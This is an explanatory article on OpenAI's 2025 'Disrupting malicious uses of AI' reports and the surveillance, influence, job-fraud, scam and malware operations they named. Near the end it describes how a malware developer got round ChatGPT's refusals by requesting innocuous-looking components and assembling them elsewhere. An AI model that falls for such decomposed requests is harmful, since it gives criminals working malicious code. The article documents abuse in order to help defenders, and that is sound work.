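# OpenAI's 2025 "Disrupting malicious uses of AI" reports and the operations they named

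## What the three reports are and how they judge an operation

In 2025 OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, published three threat reports on the abuse it had found on its service and what it had done about it. They cover people and groups, called "threat actors", whom OpenAI banned for surveillance work, covert propaganda, employment fraud, scams and hacking. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) came out on 21 February, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) on 5 June and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) on 7 October. All three reports claim that AI helped these groups do what they were already doing, only faster. Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) introduced the October report on OpenAI's website, writing that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and do not gain new offensive capability from the company's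 models.

The reports have 25 case-study headings between them. Sorted by kind of abuse, they look like this:

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Covert influence operations | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Fake job applicants | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scams | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hacking | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| All headings | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Named authors | 4 | 5 | 7 |

A heading in these reports doesn't always cover a single operation or a single kind of activity. The October report groups scam networks from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria under one heading, and one of the June report's influence cases was at least as much an attempt to recruit informants. For its own tally, OpenAI counts networks, and it said in October that it had disrupted and reported over 40 since February 2024.

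The series began on 14 February 2024, when OpenAI, working with Microsoft, closed the accounts of five state-affiliated hacking groups and described them in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024). On 30 May, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) described five covert influence operations, which are attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. In October, OpenAI reported in *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) that it had disrupted more than 20 operations since the start of the year.

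Ben Nimmo is the first author listed on all three 2025 reports, and Albert Zhang is the only other author named on all three. OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), the transcript of a public conversation that October, lists Nimmo as principal investigator on the company's intelligence and investigations team, a group of analysts, investigators and security engineers. Before joining OpenAI, he co-founded the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, became the first head of investigations at the network-analysis firm Graphika, and led global threat intelligence at Meta.

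OpenAI says it publishes the series partly so that other companies, governments and researchers can use the findings to strengthen their own defenses. It also makes a political argument. All three reports open by linking the bans to "democratic AI", which OpenAI defined in October as AI "shaped by the democratic principles America has always stood for". OpenAI contrasts this with authoritarian regimes, which it says might use AI to amass power, control their citizens, and threaten or coerce other states. The February report takes this language from the company's Economic Blueprint of January 2025, and the later two take it from its March 2025 submission to the White House science office on a national AI plan. The same passages include ordinary crime, such as scams and spam, as a further harm to prevent. By October OpenAI was writing of China's progress with an "autocratic version of AI",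 and it presented the accounts it had banned there as a glimpse of how that version works. On its website OpenAI filed all three reports under "Global Affairs", and the February one under "Security" as well. It filed the announcements of February and May 2024 under "Security" alone, as it did the next report in the series, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (25 February 2026).

### How OpenAI writes up a case

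Most of the case studies go through the same four steps: actor, behavior, completions and impact. OpenAI explained in October 2024 that this scheme is a variation on Graphika's "ABC" framework of actor, behavior and content. A completion is the text, code or image that a model returns in response to a prompt, so replacing "content" with "completions" shifts the focus from what an operation published to what it asked a model to produce.

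The "actor" heading covers attribution, the judgment about who is behind an operation. OpenAI is only as specific as it thinks the evidence allows. In June it linked one influence operation to a named marketing company in the Philippines, but more often it gives only a likely country. The evidence for the country is mostly circumstantial. In February's surveillance case, the operators wrote their prompts in Chinese, kept mainland Chinese business hours, and used the model with a volume and variety that suggested they were typing by hand. Hackers leave more technical traces. In one case in the October report, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that, according to outside reporting, had also sent phishing messages. A set of Korean-language accounts in the same report matched the working hours, themes and methods that security researchers associate with North Korea,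 but OpenAI still declined to attribute them to North Korea on its own authority.

"Behavior" covers what the operators used the model for, how they organized the work, and which platforms they posted or messaged on. Much of the case against an account rests on this step, because a single request often proves little. Honest users ask every day for help translating a text, modifying code or building a website. OpenAI uses the term "gray zone" for such requests, which could be innocent or abusive depending on context. It says it judges patterns of conduct over time and gives little weight to any isolated exchange.

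In the "completions" step, OpenAI then describes the output. It classifies propaganda by topic, language and length, and most scams by stages of the fraud. For hacking, it sorts examples into a table based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques, with extra categories that Microsoft proposed in 2024 for language models. Drafting a phishing email, for instance, goes under "LLM-supported social engineering".

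OpenAI judges "impact" differently for different kinds of abuse. It rates influence operations by how far their content spread. For hackers, it asks whether the model gave them anything they could not have found in public sources, which does not establish whether they broke into anyone's computer. For scams, it looks for signs that victims paid. It gives no verdict on the cases of fake job applicants because, it says, an assessment "would require inputs from multiple stakeholders". Two sections of the October report, on scams and on users linked to the Chinese government, do not follow the four steps and read as short thematic essays, so readers cannot compare them with the other cases point by point.

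OpenAI gives many of the operations a name, usually a pun on some detail of the case. It called the Philippine operation "High Five" because the operators ran five TikTok channels, put emojis in many of their comments and kept a mostly positive tone. OpenAI tends to keep a group's existing industry label if it has one, so names such as STORM-2035 appear in the same report.

### The view from inside the chat window

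OpenAI argues that these reports are valuable because an AI company sees a different stage of a threat actor's work than other firms do. In October 2024 it observed that threat actors mostly used its models after they had acquired internet access, email addresses and social media accounts, but before they released finished posts or malware. Email and internet providers, which OpenAI calls "upstream", can see the preparations, and social media platforms, which it calls "downstream", can see the finished product, while the AI company sees the drafts in between.

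In February 2025 OpenAI added that threat actors often used its models for several tasks at once, such as debugging code in one conversation and writing articles in another, so a single account could reveal a link between activities that had looked unrelated from outside. Its best example is an account that wrote material for two Iranian influence operations that analysts had always reported as separate. OpenAI called the overlap small and isolated, and said it raised the question of whether the two operations cooperated but didn't settle it. The company also acknowledged that an AI firm needs people and tools to look for abuse, and that what it learns can supplement other firms' defenses but cannot replace them.

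Users can be remarkably candid in their chats. OpenAI can see the time and language of each prompt and completion, along with anything users paste in. Scammers paste their targets' replies to have them translated, and malware authors paste code that crashes together with the error message. Members of one Chinese influence operation had ChatGPT draft a performance review describing how they had built and run the operation, and the description closely matched what OpenAI then found on social media. But OpenAI can't always verify what users say in prompts. One user in that operation claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, and OpenAI had no independent evidence either way.

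Outside its own chats, OpenAI is in much the same position as any other researcher. To learn whether a comment ever appeared, its investigators search public platforms for matching text. Sometimes they find it within the hostile account's own replies, and sometimes, as with the comments on Chinese dissident groups in February's surveillance case, they find nothing. To estimate readership, they depend on public counts of followers, views and likes, which operators can inflate with inauthentic engagement (reactions they produce themselves or buy). Their evidence of financial losses is limited to conversations about money. The romance scammers in the February report discussed individual payments of thousands of dollars with their targets, and OpenAI inferred that some people had probably lost money, but it could not see whether any transfer took place. The company can also watch somebody plan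 or debug a surveillance tool and never learn whether it ran. Threat actors increasingly use several AI models for different parts of a job, so OpenAI sees even less of what they do. In the October conversation, Nimmo compared the result to briefly shining a flashlight onto a set of activity.

Other companies supply some of the missing information. OpenAI investigated one Cambodian network in the February report after a tip from Meta. The network ran a task scam, a fraud that offers high pay for trivial online work and then makes the victim pay to collect it. A lead from Meta also led to the June investigation of a Chinese operation that posted on both sides of American political disputes. In February, an unnamed partner pointed OpenAI to accounts possibly tied to North Korean hackers.

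OpenAI also shares information with others. After banning the romance scammers, it passed its findings to other companies, and Meta used them to trace the activity to a newly established scam compound in Cambodia. The published account of the network's location therefore relies on evidence from both companies. While debugging code, the suspected North Korean hackers had exposed web addresses that held malicious files unknown to security vendors. OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and a number of vendors now detect the files. In June, OpenAI worked with a code-hosting company to take down a repository that was spreading malware. OpenAI says it also informed unnamed "relevant authorities" about scams and fake job applicants.

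### The Breakout Scale

Only the influence operations receive a number for their impact. It comes from the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo published in 2020 through the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. He started from a practical difficulty: investigators who expose an operation seldom have reliable information about what it was trying to achieve, and so cannot measure its success against its aims. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed to compare operations by what anyone can observe and check as soon as the content is online, above all how many platforms it is on and how many communities it reaches. The analyst then does not need to measure changes in the behavior of the people targeted, as Brookings noted in *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020). The six categories are these:

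1. The operation spreads within one community on one platform.
2. It spreads in one community across several platforms, or across several communities on one platform.
3. It spreads across several social media platforms and reaches several communities.
4. It breaks out of social media completely, and mainstream media amplify it.
5. High-profile individuals, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it.
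6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

The scale therefore measures spread, which is only a proxy for persuasion. A widely seen falsehood that nobody believed would rate above one that changed the minds of a small group. Category 6 is a partial exception, since a call for violence is enough to put an operation there, however small its audience.

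At the bottom of the scale, the difference between Categories 1 and 2 reflects where the operators posted and indicates very little about who read the posts. OpenAI usually describes Category 2 as activity on multiple platforms with little or no sign that real people picked the content up. In June, the company put an Iran-linked operation in Category 1 and a Chinese one in Category 2. Typical posts from the Iranian operation drew a few hundred views and no likes, and most posts from the Chinese one drew few likes or none. The Iranian posts had appeared only on X and the Chinese ones on several platforms.

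The reports' lead author devised the scale they use to rate impact, and OpenAI's own investigators assign the ratings. In 2025 they rated eleven influence operations, placing eight in Category 2 and one each in Categories 1, 3 and 4. The Category 3 rating was provisional because it depended on the views and likes being genuine. The scale fits operations aimed at a mass audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) proposes a different framework for those that are not, and OpenAI wrote in *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* (2026) that anyone still measuring China's operations by likes and retweets was "missing the point".

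OpenAI can also change a rating after publication in response to outside evidence. In October 2024 it placed a Russian operation it calls "Stop News" in Category 3, largely because several British websites seemed to have partnered with the operation. VIGINUM, the French government service that tracks foreign interference online, and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictitious and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add their content without the site administrators' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category 2 a year after first assigning it.

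## Surveillance requests and covert influence operations

In 2025 OpenAI found several people, apparently in China or linked to its government, who wanted help designing or selling surveillance tools. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had put one into operation.

### Tools for watching critics abroad and at home

In the February case, which OpenAI named "Peer Review", the operators of a group of accounts promoted a product they called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". They had ChatGPT write detailed descriptions of it in the style of sales pitches. According to the pitches, the assistant collected posts and comments from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit, and picked out conversations about Chinese politics for the Chinese authorities, especially calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. The operators also had ChatGPT proofread claims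 that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in Germany, Britain, the United States and elsewhere.

OpenAI could not verify these descriptions, and people who write sales pitches have a reason to overstate what their product does and who is buying it. The group's other requests make the tool's stated purpose more believable, though they don't identify its customers. Members asked ChatGPT to translate and analyze screenshots of English-language documents, some of which announced protests in Western cities for the rights of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from northwestern China. The group had said its tool could find events of this kind.

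A separate account in the group asked ChatGPT to debug and modify code that appeared to run the monitoring tool. For its analysis, the code relied mostly on a small version of Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. OpenAI saw no sign of the tool running on OpenAI's models and could not tell whether anyone had deployed it elsewhere. eWeek's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT "Seem to Originate from China"*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Meta did not confirm its model was involved and said that if it was, it was one of many available, including Chinese ones.

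The same user also mentioned Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and an unspecified DeepSeek model. Nimmo didn't know why anyone would need so many models, but he suggested in Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) that the operators may have wanted to "break up their signal", which would let each company see only part of their work.

Some press coverage was more definite than OpenAI's report. Metz (2025), in *OpenAI Uncovers Evidence of A.I.-Powered Chinese Surveillance Tool*, wrote in the New York Times that a Chinese security operation "had built" the tool. OpenAI's report supports the weaker statement that people who were probably in China worked on code for such a tool and claimed to be supplying the security services.

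The October report describes similar requests from other users. One user, who may have been using a VPN to reach ChatGPT from China, asked for promotional materials and project plans for a social media "probe", purportedly for a government client. The user said the probe could scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. A second user, who OpenAI thought was likely connected to a government entity, asked for help writing a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". This system would compare transport bookings with police records to warn early of travel by people classed as "Uyghur-related" and high-risk, a category the user never defined.

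The first user asked ChatGPT for marketing and planning documents and the second for a general proposal, but neither asked it to do any monitoring. OpenAI therefore could not tell whether either system existed or what technology it would have used. The requests are good evidence that somebody thought such systems worth proposing, but we can learn very little from them about what the Chinese police can do.

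Other users, also apparently linked to Chinese government entities, asked ChatGPT about particular critics. One asked who was funding an X account that criticized the Chinese government, and another asked who had organized a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not include the funding sources or the organizers' names. A third user had it find and summarize daily news relevant to China, including on the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre and the Dalai Lama's birthday. OpenAI compared some of these requests to what earlier users would have done with a search engine.

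OpenAI judged that these were individuals using ChatGPT on their own, not institutions adopting it on a large scale, and called its evidence a limited snapshot. Some coverage dropped that distinction. Chen and Lu, in *OpenAI Warns China Is Weaponizing ChatGPT*, reported for the broadcaster TaiwanPlus that "the Chinese government" had used ChatGPT for surveillance. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. According to the user, these operations involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the teams' own machines. ChatGPT refused to help this user plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterward, but the campaign apparently went ahead without it. CyberScoop's *Chinese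 group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* noted that all of this rests on a single account.

### Sponsored Discontent: articles in the Latin American press

The influence operations left more public evidence because their operators wanted people to see what they wrote. The one OpenAI rated highest in 2025 was "Sponsored Discontent", from the February report. Its operators prompted ChatGPT in Chinese, mostly during business hours in mainland China, and produced two very different kinds of text.

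The first was a series of short comments attacking Cai Xia, a dissident who once taught at the Chinese Communist Party's Central Party School. The operators showed ChatGPT her posts or videos and asked for responses. Some responses questioned her knowledge of Taiwan or Chinese literature, and others accused her of visa irregularities. Accounts posing as Americans or Indians posted the comments on X. These accounts had few followers and drew almost no reaction. The comments looked like the work of "Spamouflage", a Chinese influence operation that researchers have followed for years, and OpenAI wrote that it might have attributed them to Spamouflage if it had seen only these comments.

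The same accounts also produced long news articles in Spanish. The operators had ChatGPT translate and expand publicly available Chinese-language articles, and news sites in Latin America often published the results on the same day. The articles focused on homelessness, drug use, political violence and inequality in the United States, presented these as signs of a failing society, and criticized both main American parties. The operators were especially active before APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies, held its November 2024 summit in Peru.

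OpenAI lists 19 headlines that it matched to text from these accounts. Fourteen appeared in Peruvian outlets, including six in the newspaper La República, and the other five appeared in Mexico, Ecuador and Spain. Almost all of the sites credited the same person, whom some identified as the legal representative of Jilin Yousen Culture Communication, which OpenAI believes is a Chinese company.

At least some of the articles were probably paid placements. The Peruvian site Wapa labeled one "patrocinado" (sponsored), and the operators used ChatGPT to translate references to receipts from a Latin American news organization. OpenAI didn't establish how many articles were paid for, or whether the editors knew where the texts came from.

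OpenAI placed the operation in Category 4, for breakout into mainstream media, because the news sites have a wide readership. It could not find out how many people had read the articles, so the rating reflects the size of the outlets rather than the articles' own audience. Payment makes the rating even harder to interpret. A sponsored article and a false story that an editor runs without being paid would both count as Category 4, although only the second requires the operation to persuade someone outside it.

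The operators used ChatGPT to turn Chinese source material into usable Spanish quickly, but the money or contacts that got the articles into print came from elsewhere. The case shows more about what an AI company can detect than about what ChatGPT added to the operation. Nimmo said in the Axios article that his team could not have connected the tweets with the articles without seeing how the operators used AI. He also said that, as far as OpenAI knew, nobody had previously found a Chinese operation translating long articles into Spanish and publishing them in Latin America.

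### Operations that replied to themselves

The operators of "Sneer Review", a likely Chinese operation in the June report, used ChatGPT to write both posts and replies meant to look like public reactions. One account would publish a post, and a series of others would reply. Most of the comments were in English and Chinese, with a few in Urdu, and OpenAI found many of them on TikTok and X. Some commenters' screen names didn't match the language they wrote in. An account with a Korean name posted in Urdu, and others with Thai and Hebrew names posted in English.

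The operation got its name from its attack on *Reversed Front*, a Taiwanese video and board game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party. The operators generated dozens of critical comments about the game in Chinese. They then used ChatGPT to write a long article claiming that the game had drawn a widespread backlash, and posted it on an online forum. Readers who looked for evidence of the backlash could have found the operation's own comments.

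They used a similar method against Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticized Chinese investment in the province of Balochistan. A TikTok account and a Facebook page connected to the network posted a video falsely accusing her of appearing in a pornographic film. OpenAI counted 220 comments that the operators had generated for this attack, while the TikTok video displayed 199. OpenAI concluded that most of the visible reaction probably came from the operation. Some commenters may still have been real, since the operators may not have posted everything they generated.

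The network wrote comments both supporting and opposing the closure of USAID, the American foreign aid agency. It argued in some of the supporting comments that the United States could no longer afford aid because of the economic hardship its own tariffs had caused.

The operators also used ChatGPT for office work. The performance review they had it draft set out timelines, target platforms and routine account maintenance, including logging in to each account to check that it still worked. Another document was an essay, in the style of an official public security text, on how officers should cultivate self-discipline and follow Xi Jinping's teachings on the rule of law. These documents are consistent with an organization whose staff report to managers, but they don't identify it. An NPR story carried by the Boston broadcaster GBH in June 2025 gives the same account of the operation, but it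 relies on OpenAI's report and a press call, so it isn't independent confirmation.

OpenAI put Sneer Review at the low end of Category 3, assuming its audience was real. Two TikTok videos together had 25,000 likes, and posts by the main X account typically had about 10,000 views each. If those numbers were genuine, the operation had found an audience on more than one platform. OpenAI had good reason to doubt them, because the network had written many of the comments on the same posts and could have bought or produced the likes and views too. On Facebook, one of its videos had over 1,000 likes but only 21 shares and no comments, an odd pattern for a video that people had really watched. Neither of its two Facebook pages had any followers. OpenAI said it would lower the rating if more evidence emerged that most of the likes and views were also fake.

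The February report describes how a network focused on Ghana's December 2024 presidential election inflated its engagement. OpenAI linked the network to DigitSol, a company with offices in the United Arab Emirates and Ghana. The operators ran a supposed youth initiative called "Empowering Ghana" in support of Vice-President Bawumia, and regularly had ChatGPT write sets of 30 comments praising him. A single account would then post all 30 in reply to one of the initiative's posts. Many of the initiative's Instagram posts had 30 to 32 comments, so probably no more than two on each came from real readers.

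The follower count was just as doubtful. "Empowering Ghana" had about 900,000 followers on Instagram, but Instagram's data indicated that 54% of them also followed one account about Australian legislation. Half a million people are unlikely to have taken an interest in both independently. On X, the initiative had 1,535 followers. OpenAI banned the accounts before the vote and rated the operation Category 2.

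"High Five", the Philippine operation in the June report, worked in the same way but with larger numbers. OpenAI linked it to the marketing company Comm&Sense and found that its operators had posted at least thousands of comments, usually of ten words or fewer, praising President Marcos or criticizing Vice-President Sara Duterte. On Facebook they tried to flood the comment sections of news reports, with little success. They generated several hundred comments on one post by the broadcaster ABS-CBN that received about 23,000. Comm&Sense had not answered the Philippine Daily Inquirer's request for comment when *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov't drive* (2025) was published. Duterte cited OpenAI's report when she asked why a House inquiry into online disinformation had left the firm out, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database.

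### Invented veterans and paid interviews

The operators of the Chinese operation "Uncle Spam" used ChatGPT to write posts for and against tariffs, and often produced opposing messages on American politics in the same session. OpenAI concluded that they wanted to exploit existing divisions among Americans rather than promote a position of their own. They also invented American military veterans who were critical of the Trump administration. They used ChatGPT's image generator to make logos for profile pictures, including one for a group called "Veterans for Justice" on the social network Bluesky.

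The operators asked ChatGPT what times of day would bring their posts the most engagement. When Meta first described this group in 2022, it noticed that its members posted during Chinese working hours, when most Americans were asleep, so the question may mean that they had learned from that mistake. Asking doesn't seem to have helped much. Some of the accounts had thousands of followers, but OpenAI could not tell whether those were real people, and few of them reacted to the posts. OpenAI rated the operation Category 2.

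Uncle Spam's operators also repeatedly asked for code to extract profiles and follower lists from X and Bluesky, and for guidance on analyzing that data for personal characteristics and links to organizations. One operation can therefore combine propaganda and surveillance, though OpenAI's separate headings tend to obscure this. The Breakout rating covers only the propaganda. OpenAI did not report what happened to any data the operators collected.

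OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes a similar later case, in which accounts, again likely from China, generated comments and cartoons against American tariffs and technology policy and also asked for help designing social media monitoring systems. The campaign does not appear to have been effective, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026).

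"VAGue Focus", from the June report, is the hardest influence case to rate because its operators mainly sought information. They posed on X as journalists at "Focus Lens News" and consultants at "Visionary Advisory Group". They used ChatGPT to translate an offer of $2,000 an hour for interviews about American economic policy, as well as offers to buy classified documents. OpenAI could not determine whether they had sent the offers or obtained anything, so it rated only the public posts, placing them at the low end of Category 2.

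### All eleven ratings

OpenAI also placed "Helgoland Bite" in Category 2, toward the upper end. Its operators, who were apparently in Russia, wrote in German about Germany's 2025 election and supported the party Alternative für Deutschland. They posted through an X account with over 27,000 followers and a Telegram channel with 1,755 subscribers. A website in the Pravda network, which VIGINUM has tied to Moscow, regularly republished the channel's posts word for word.

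The likely Chinese operators of "Nine—emdash Line" criticized President Marcos, accused Vietnam of environmental damage in the South China Sea, and attacked Hong Kong democracy activists in Cantonese. Often the only replies to their posts came from their own accounts. In one exchange on X, one of their accounts attacked the activists and another defended them. OpenAI noted that the Philippine news site Philstar.com had independently discovered part of the network, so this is one of the few cases with evidence from outside the AI and social media companies.

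The table lists all eleven operations from the highest rating to the lowest. Five of them likely came from China.

| Operation | Report | Likely origin | Main targets | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored Discontent | February | China | Latin American readers; Cai Xia | 4 |
| Sneer Review | June | China | A Taiwanese game; Mahrang Baloch; debate over USAID | 3, low end, if the engagement was real |
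| Helgoland Bite | June | Russia | Germany's 2025 election | 2, upper end |
| High Five | June | Philippines | Philippine politics | 2 |
| Ghana election network | February | Company with offices in the UAE and Ghana | Ghana's 2024 presidential election | 2 |
| Uncle Spam | June | China | American political debates | 2 |
| Nine—emdash Line | October | China | The Philippines, Vietnam, Hong Kong and the US | 2 |
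| Stop News | October | Russia | Audiences in Africa; Ukraine and its supporters | 2, lowered from 3 |
| VAGue Focus | June | China | People in the US and Europe with useful information | 2, low end, public posts only |
| Iranian influence nexus | February | Iran | Israel and the US | 2, low end |
| STORM-2035 | June | Iran | Debates in the US, UK, Ireland and Venezuela | 1 |

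## Fake job applicants, scam networks and malware

The people behind the fake job applications, scams and malware wanted salaries, victims' savings or passwords, and their chats seldom show whether they got them. Court records and other companies' findings are therefore more important evidence here than for influence operations, whose audiences outsiders can at least roughly count.

### Remote jobs under false names

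In a deceptive employment scheme, people get remote jobs under false identities, often to earn money for North Korea. In February OpenAI banned dozens of accounts that it linked to such schemes. The account holders had asked ChatGPT for help at every stage, from the first application to the daily work.

The operators began by inventing applicants with résumés, cover letters and online profiles, often tailored to a particular job listing. They also invented other people to recommend the applicants and answer reference checks. In interviews they appear to have used ChatGPT to answer technical and behavioral questions. OpenAI didn't see them use its speech tools, so a person presumably read the answers aloud.

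An employer usually ships a new remote worker a laptop, and someone has to receive it at the address given. The operators had ChatGPT write social media posts to recruit people who would host these laptops at home or lend their identities for background checks. At least one post seemed designed to recruit Americans who wouldn't know what they were supporting. Once hired, the supposed employees used ChatGPT to write code, message coworkers, and invent excuses for avoiding video calls, working odd hours or logging in from a country they weren't supposed to be in.

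By June the operators had partly automated the first stage. In the February cases they had prompted ChatGPT by hand for each persona. Now they ran scripts that produced résumés in a loop, matched each one to a job description and kept the work history consistent. OpenAI could now also distinguish two kinds of user. Core operators ran the automation, looked for ways to track applications and wrote job ads to attract contractors. The apparent contractors filled out applications and asked the core operators about their pay and the identities they were supposed to use. Some of the people posing as applicants may have been in Africa.

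OpenAI said this activity was consistent with publicly reported North Korean schemes, but it could not determine the users' locations or nationalities. American court cases show that North Korea runs such schemes and roughly how much they earn. The announcements of those cases don't mention the banned accounts, so they leave the users' locations and nationalities unresolved.

In April 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts sentenced two New Jersey men, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, to 108 and 92 months in prison. They and their partners used the stolen identities of more than 80 Americans, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Kejia Wang supervised at least five people who together kept hundreds of company computers in their homes, which investigators call "laptop farms". The Justice Department's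 *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* covers two smaller cases from May 2026, in which Erick Prince and Matthew Knoot each received 18 months. Prosecutors brought further charges against 14 people that October, according to Otto (2026), in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*. They accused two of them, the Americans Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena, of hosting laptops and helping workers use fake identity documents, as Greig (2026) reported in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*.

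| Case | Period | US companies | Money earned | Paid to the US defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wang | 2021 to October 2024 | more than 100 | more than $5 million | $600,000 |
| Prince | June 2020 to August 2024 | more than 64 | more than $943,000 | $89,000 |
| Knoot | July 2022 to August 2023 | at least 4 | more than $250,000 | $15,100 |
| Bostelle and Pena (charged, not convicted) | 2019 to 2026 | about 70 | more than $3 million | not reported |

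In Prince's case the money comes to about $15,000 per company, which suggests that many of the jobs were short or part-time. All four schemes began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Justice Department's announcements of the Wang, Prince and Knoot sentences describe stolen identities, shell companies and remote-access equipment, but no use of AI by the workers. The schemes could evidently get people hired without ChatGPT, although we can't tell from these cases how much easier it has since made the work.

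The division of labor that OpenAI described in June 2025 has better support. Greig quotes an October 2026 FBI notice reporting that North Koreans hire South Asian and West African freelancers to apply for jobs and sit interviews, and increasingly pay freelancers a fraction of the salary to do the work as well. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) adds that the North Koreans use job boards to post fake gigs for hosting laptops or interviewing on someone's behalf, and that they pay Americans to appear on camera or take urine tests for them.

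Anthropic (2025) was more definite than OpenAI about who was involved. In August 2025 it described North Korean workers who used its chatbot, Claude, to get and keep jobs at technology companies. About 80% of their use was consistent with jobs they already held, and only 10% was interview preparation. Anthropic concluded that the workers couldn't write basic code or a professional email on their own, and that with AI, North Korea no longer had to spend years training such workers. Its examples, labelled as simulated, include questions about how to use Outlook and what a smiling emoticon means.

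This goes well beyond a gain in efficiency. However, chat records only indirectly show what people could have done alone, since capable programmers also give routine work to chatbots. The very elementary questions are the best evidence for Anthropic's conclusion.

### The ping, the zing and the sting

OpenAI describes scams in three stages. In the "ping", scammers contact strangers. In the "zing", they stir up enthusiasm or fear in anyone who answers, and in the "sting", they take money or valuable information. OpenAI introduced these terms in June to describe "Wrong Number", a task scam that likely originated in Cambodia.

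The operation got its name from a text message that went to an apparently random set of British mobile numbers, one of which belonged to an OpenAI investigator. The network offered more than $5 for a single "like" on TikTok. OpenAI found people selling 1,000 likes for under $10 on online marketplaces, so the supposed employer was offering over 500 times the going rate. Anyone who replied moved to WhatsApp and then to a "mentor" on Telegram.

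ChatGPT wrote the text message, but apparently not the standard WhatsApp greeting that followed. Most of the time, the network asked it to translate between Chinese and the targets' languages, which included English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole. During the zing, the scammers mixed instructions about the tasks with talk of bonuses. They showed some targets their supposed earnings, or paid them a small sum to build trust. They encouraged others to recruit friends, sometimes by hosting dinners. At least once, a user had ChatGPT write a conversation in which invented workers discussed their earnings.

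In the next stage, the sting, targets had to pay to unlock larger rewards, sometimes with a deposit of several hundred dollars soon after joining. Others had to pay a "handling fee", or buy cryptocurrency and send it to a "merchant" who would supposedly reimburse them. Some people later demanded refunds, so at least a few had paid, but OpenAI could not estimate how many. Other real users defended the companies on social media. Public reports suggest one reason is that some of these companies used new recruits' fees to pay existing workers just enough to keep them interested.

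The February report described an earlier task scam that offered targets work writing five-star reviews for luxury brands. Its operators translated chats between English and Urdu, and urged people who couldn't afford the "activation fee" to borrow from friends or family. Many targets were skeptical or stopped answering, and OpenAI thought the scam probably succeeded with only a small share of them.

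The romance scammers in the same report targeted men over 40, often in the medical professions. They posed as young women, using at least some photographs copied from real models or influencers, and replied to the men's posts about golf, even when the posts were months or years old. Within days they suggested moving to a more private messaging app. They used ChatGPT to translate their increasingly affectionate messages and sometimes to write replies in the voice of a flirtatious young woman. The "woman" then mentioned large profits from investing, often on the advice of a relative in finance, and offered to guide the man through the process. When a victim tried to withdraw his profits, the scammers invented a reason why he couldn't, such as an unpaid fee.

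A Cambodian network in the October report staged group conversations on WhatsApp to build trust. People who joined its groups soon saw about half a dozen accounts discussing investment, one posing as the expert and the rest as investors of varying confidence. The scammers had scripted the whole exchange in Chinese and translated it in a single block. After WhatsApp banned the groups, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them. Another network, very likely in Nigeria, asked ChatGPT how to reach wealthy Latin Americans with social media ads and had it check proposed ads against a platform's published rules.

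OpenAI found that a scam center, very probably in Myanmar, also used ChatGPT to run its office. Staff used it to organize schedules, draft announcements, manage accounts and assign desks and dormitory places, which suggests workers lived on site. Some asked what criminal penalties people faced for running online scams.

People also ask ChatGPT whether a message they have received is a scam. OpenAI reported in October that this happens millions of times a month, and estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them. It did not explain how it made the estimate, including whether it counted messages, conversations or users, or how it allowed for scammers it had not detected. If both sides of the ratio count the same thing, the estimate implies that scammers use ChatGPT at least several hundred thousand times a month. Each scam use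 can also affect far more people than a check of one suspicious message, because a scammer can send the same text to thousands.

### Malware from ordinary requests

Many of the hackers' requests were for code that also has legitimate uses. A thief can use a program that reads data saved in a browser, but so can someone moving to a new computer. Similarly, a program that sends files to a chat channel can deliver stolen data or routine backups.

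One cluster of accounts in the October report belonged to a Russian-speaking malware developer who wanted to steal passwords and cryptocurrency, control other people's computers remotely and avoid detection. ChatGPT refused plainly malicious requests, so the developer asked for components that had legitimate uses and then, OpenAI believes, assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI could not see the assembly. It inferred the purpose from the combination of requests, from how the users kept returning to the same code, and from evidence of the work that they had posted in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals.

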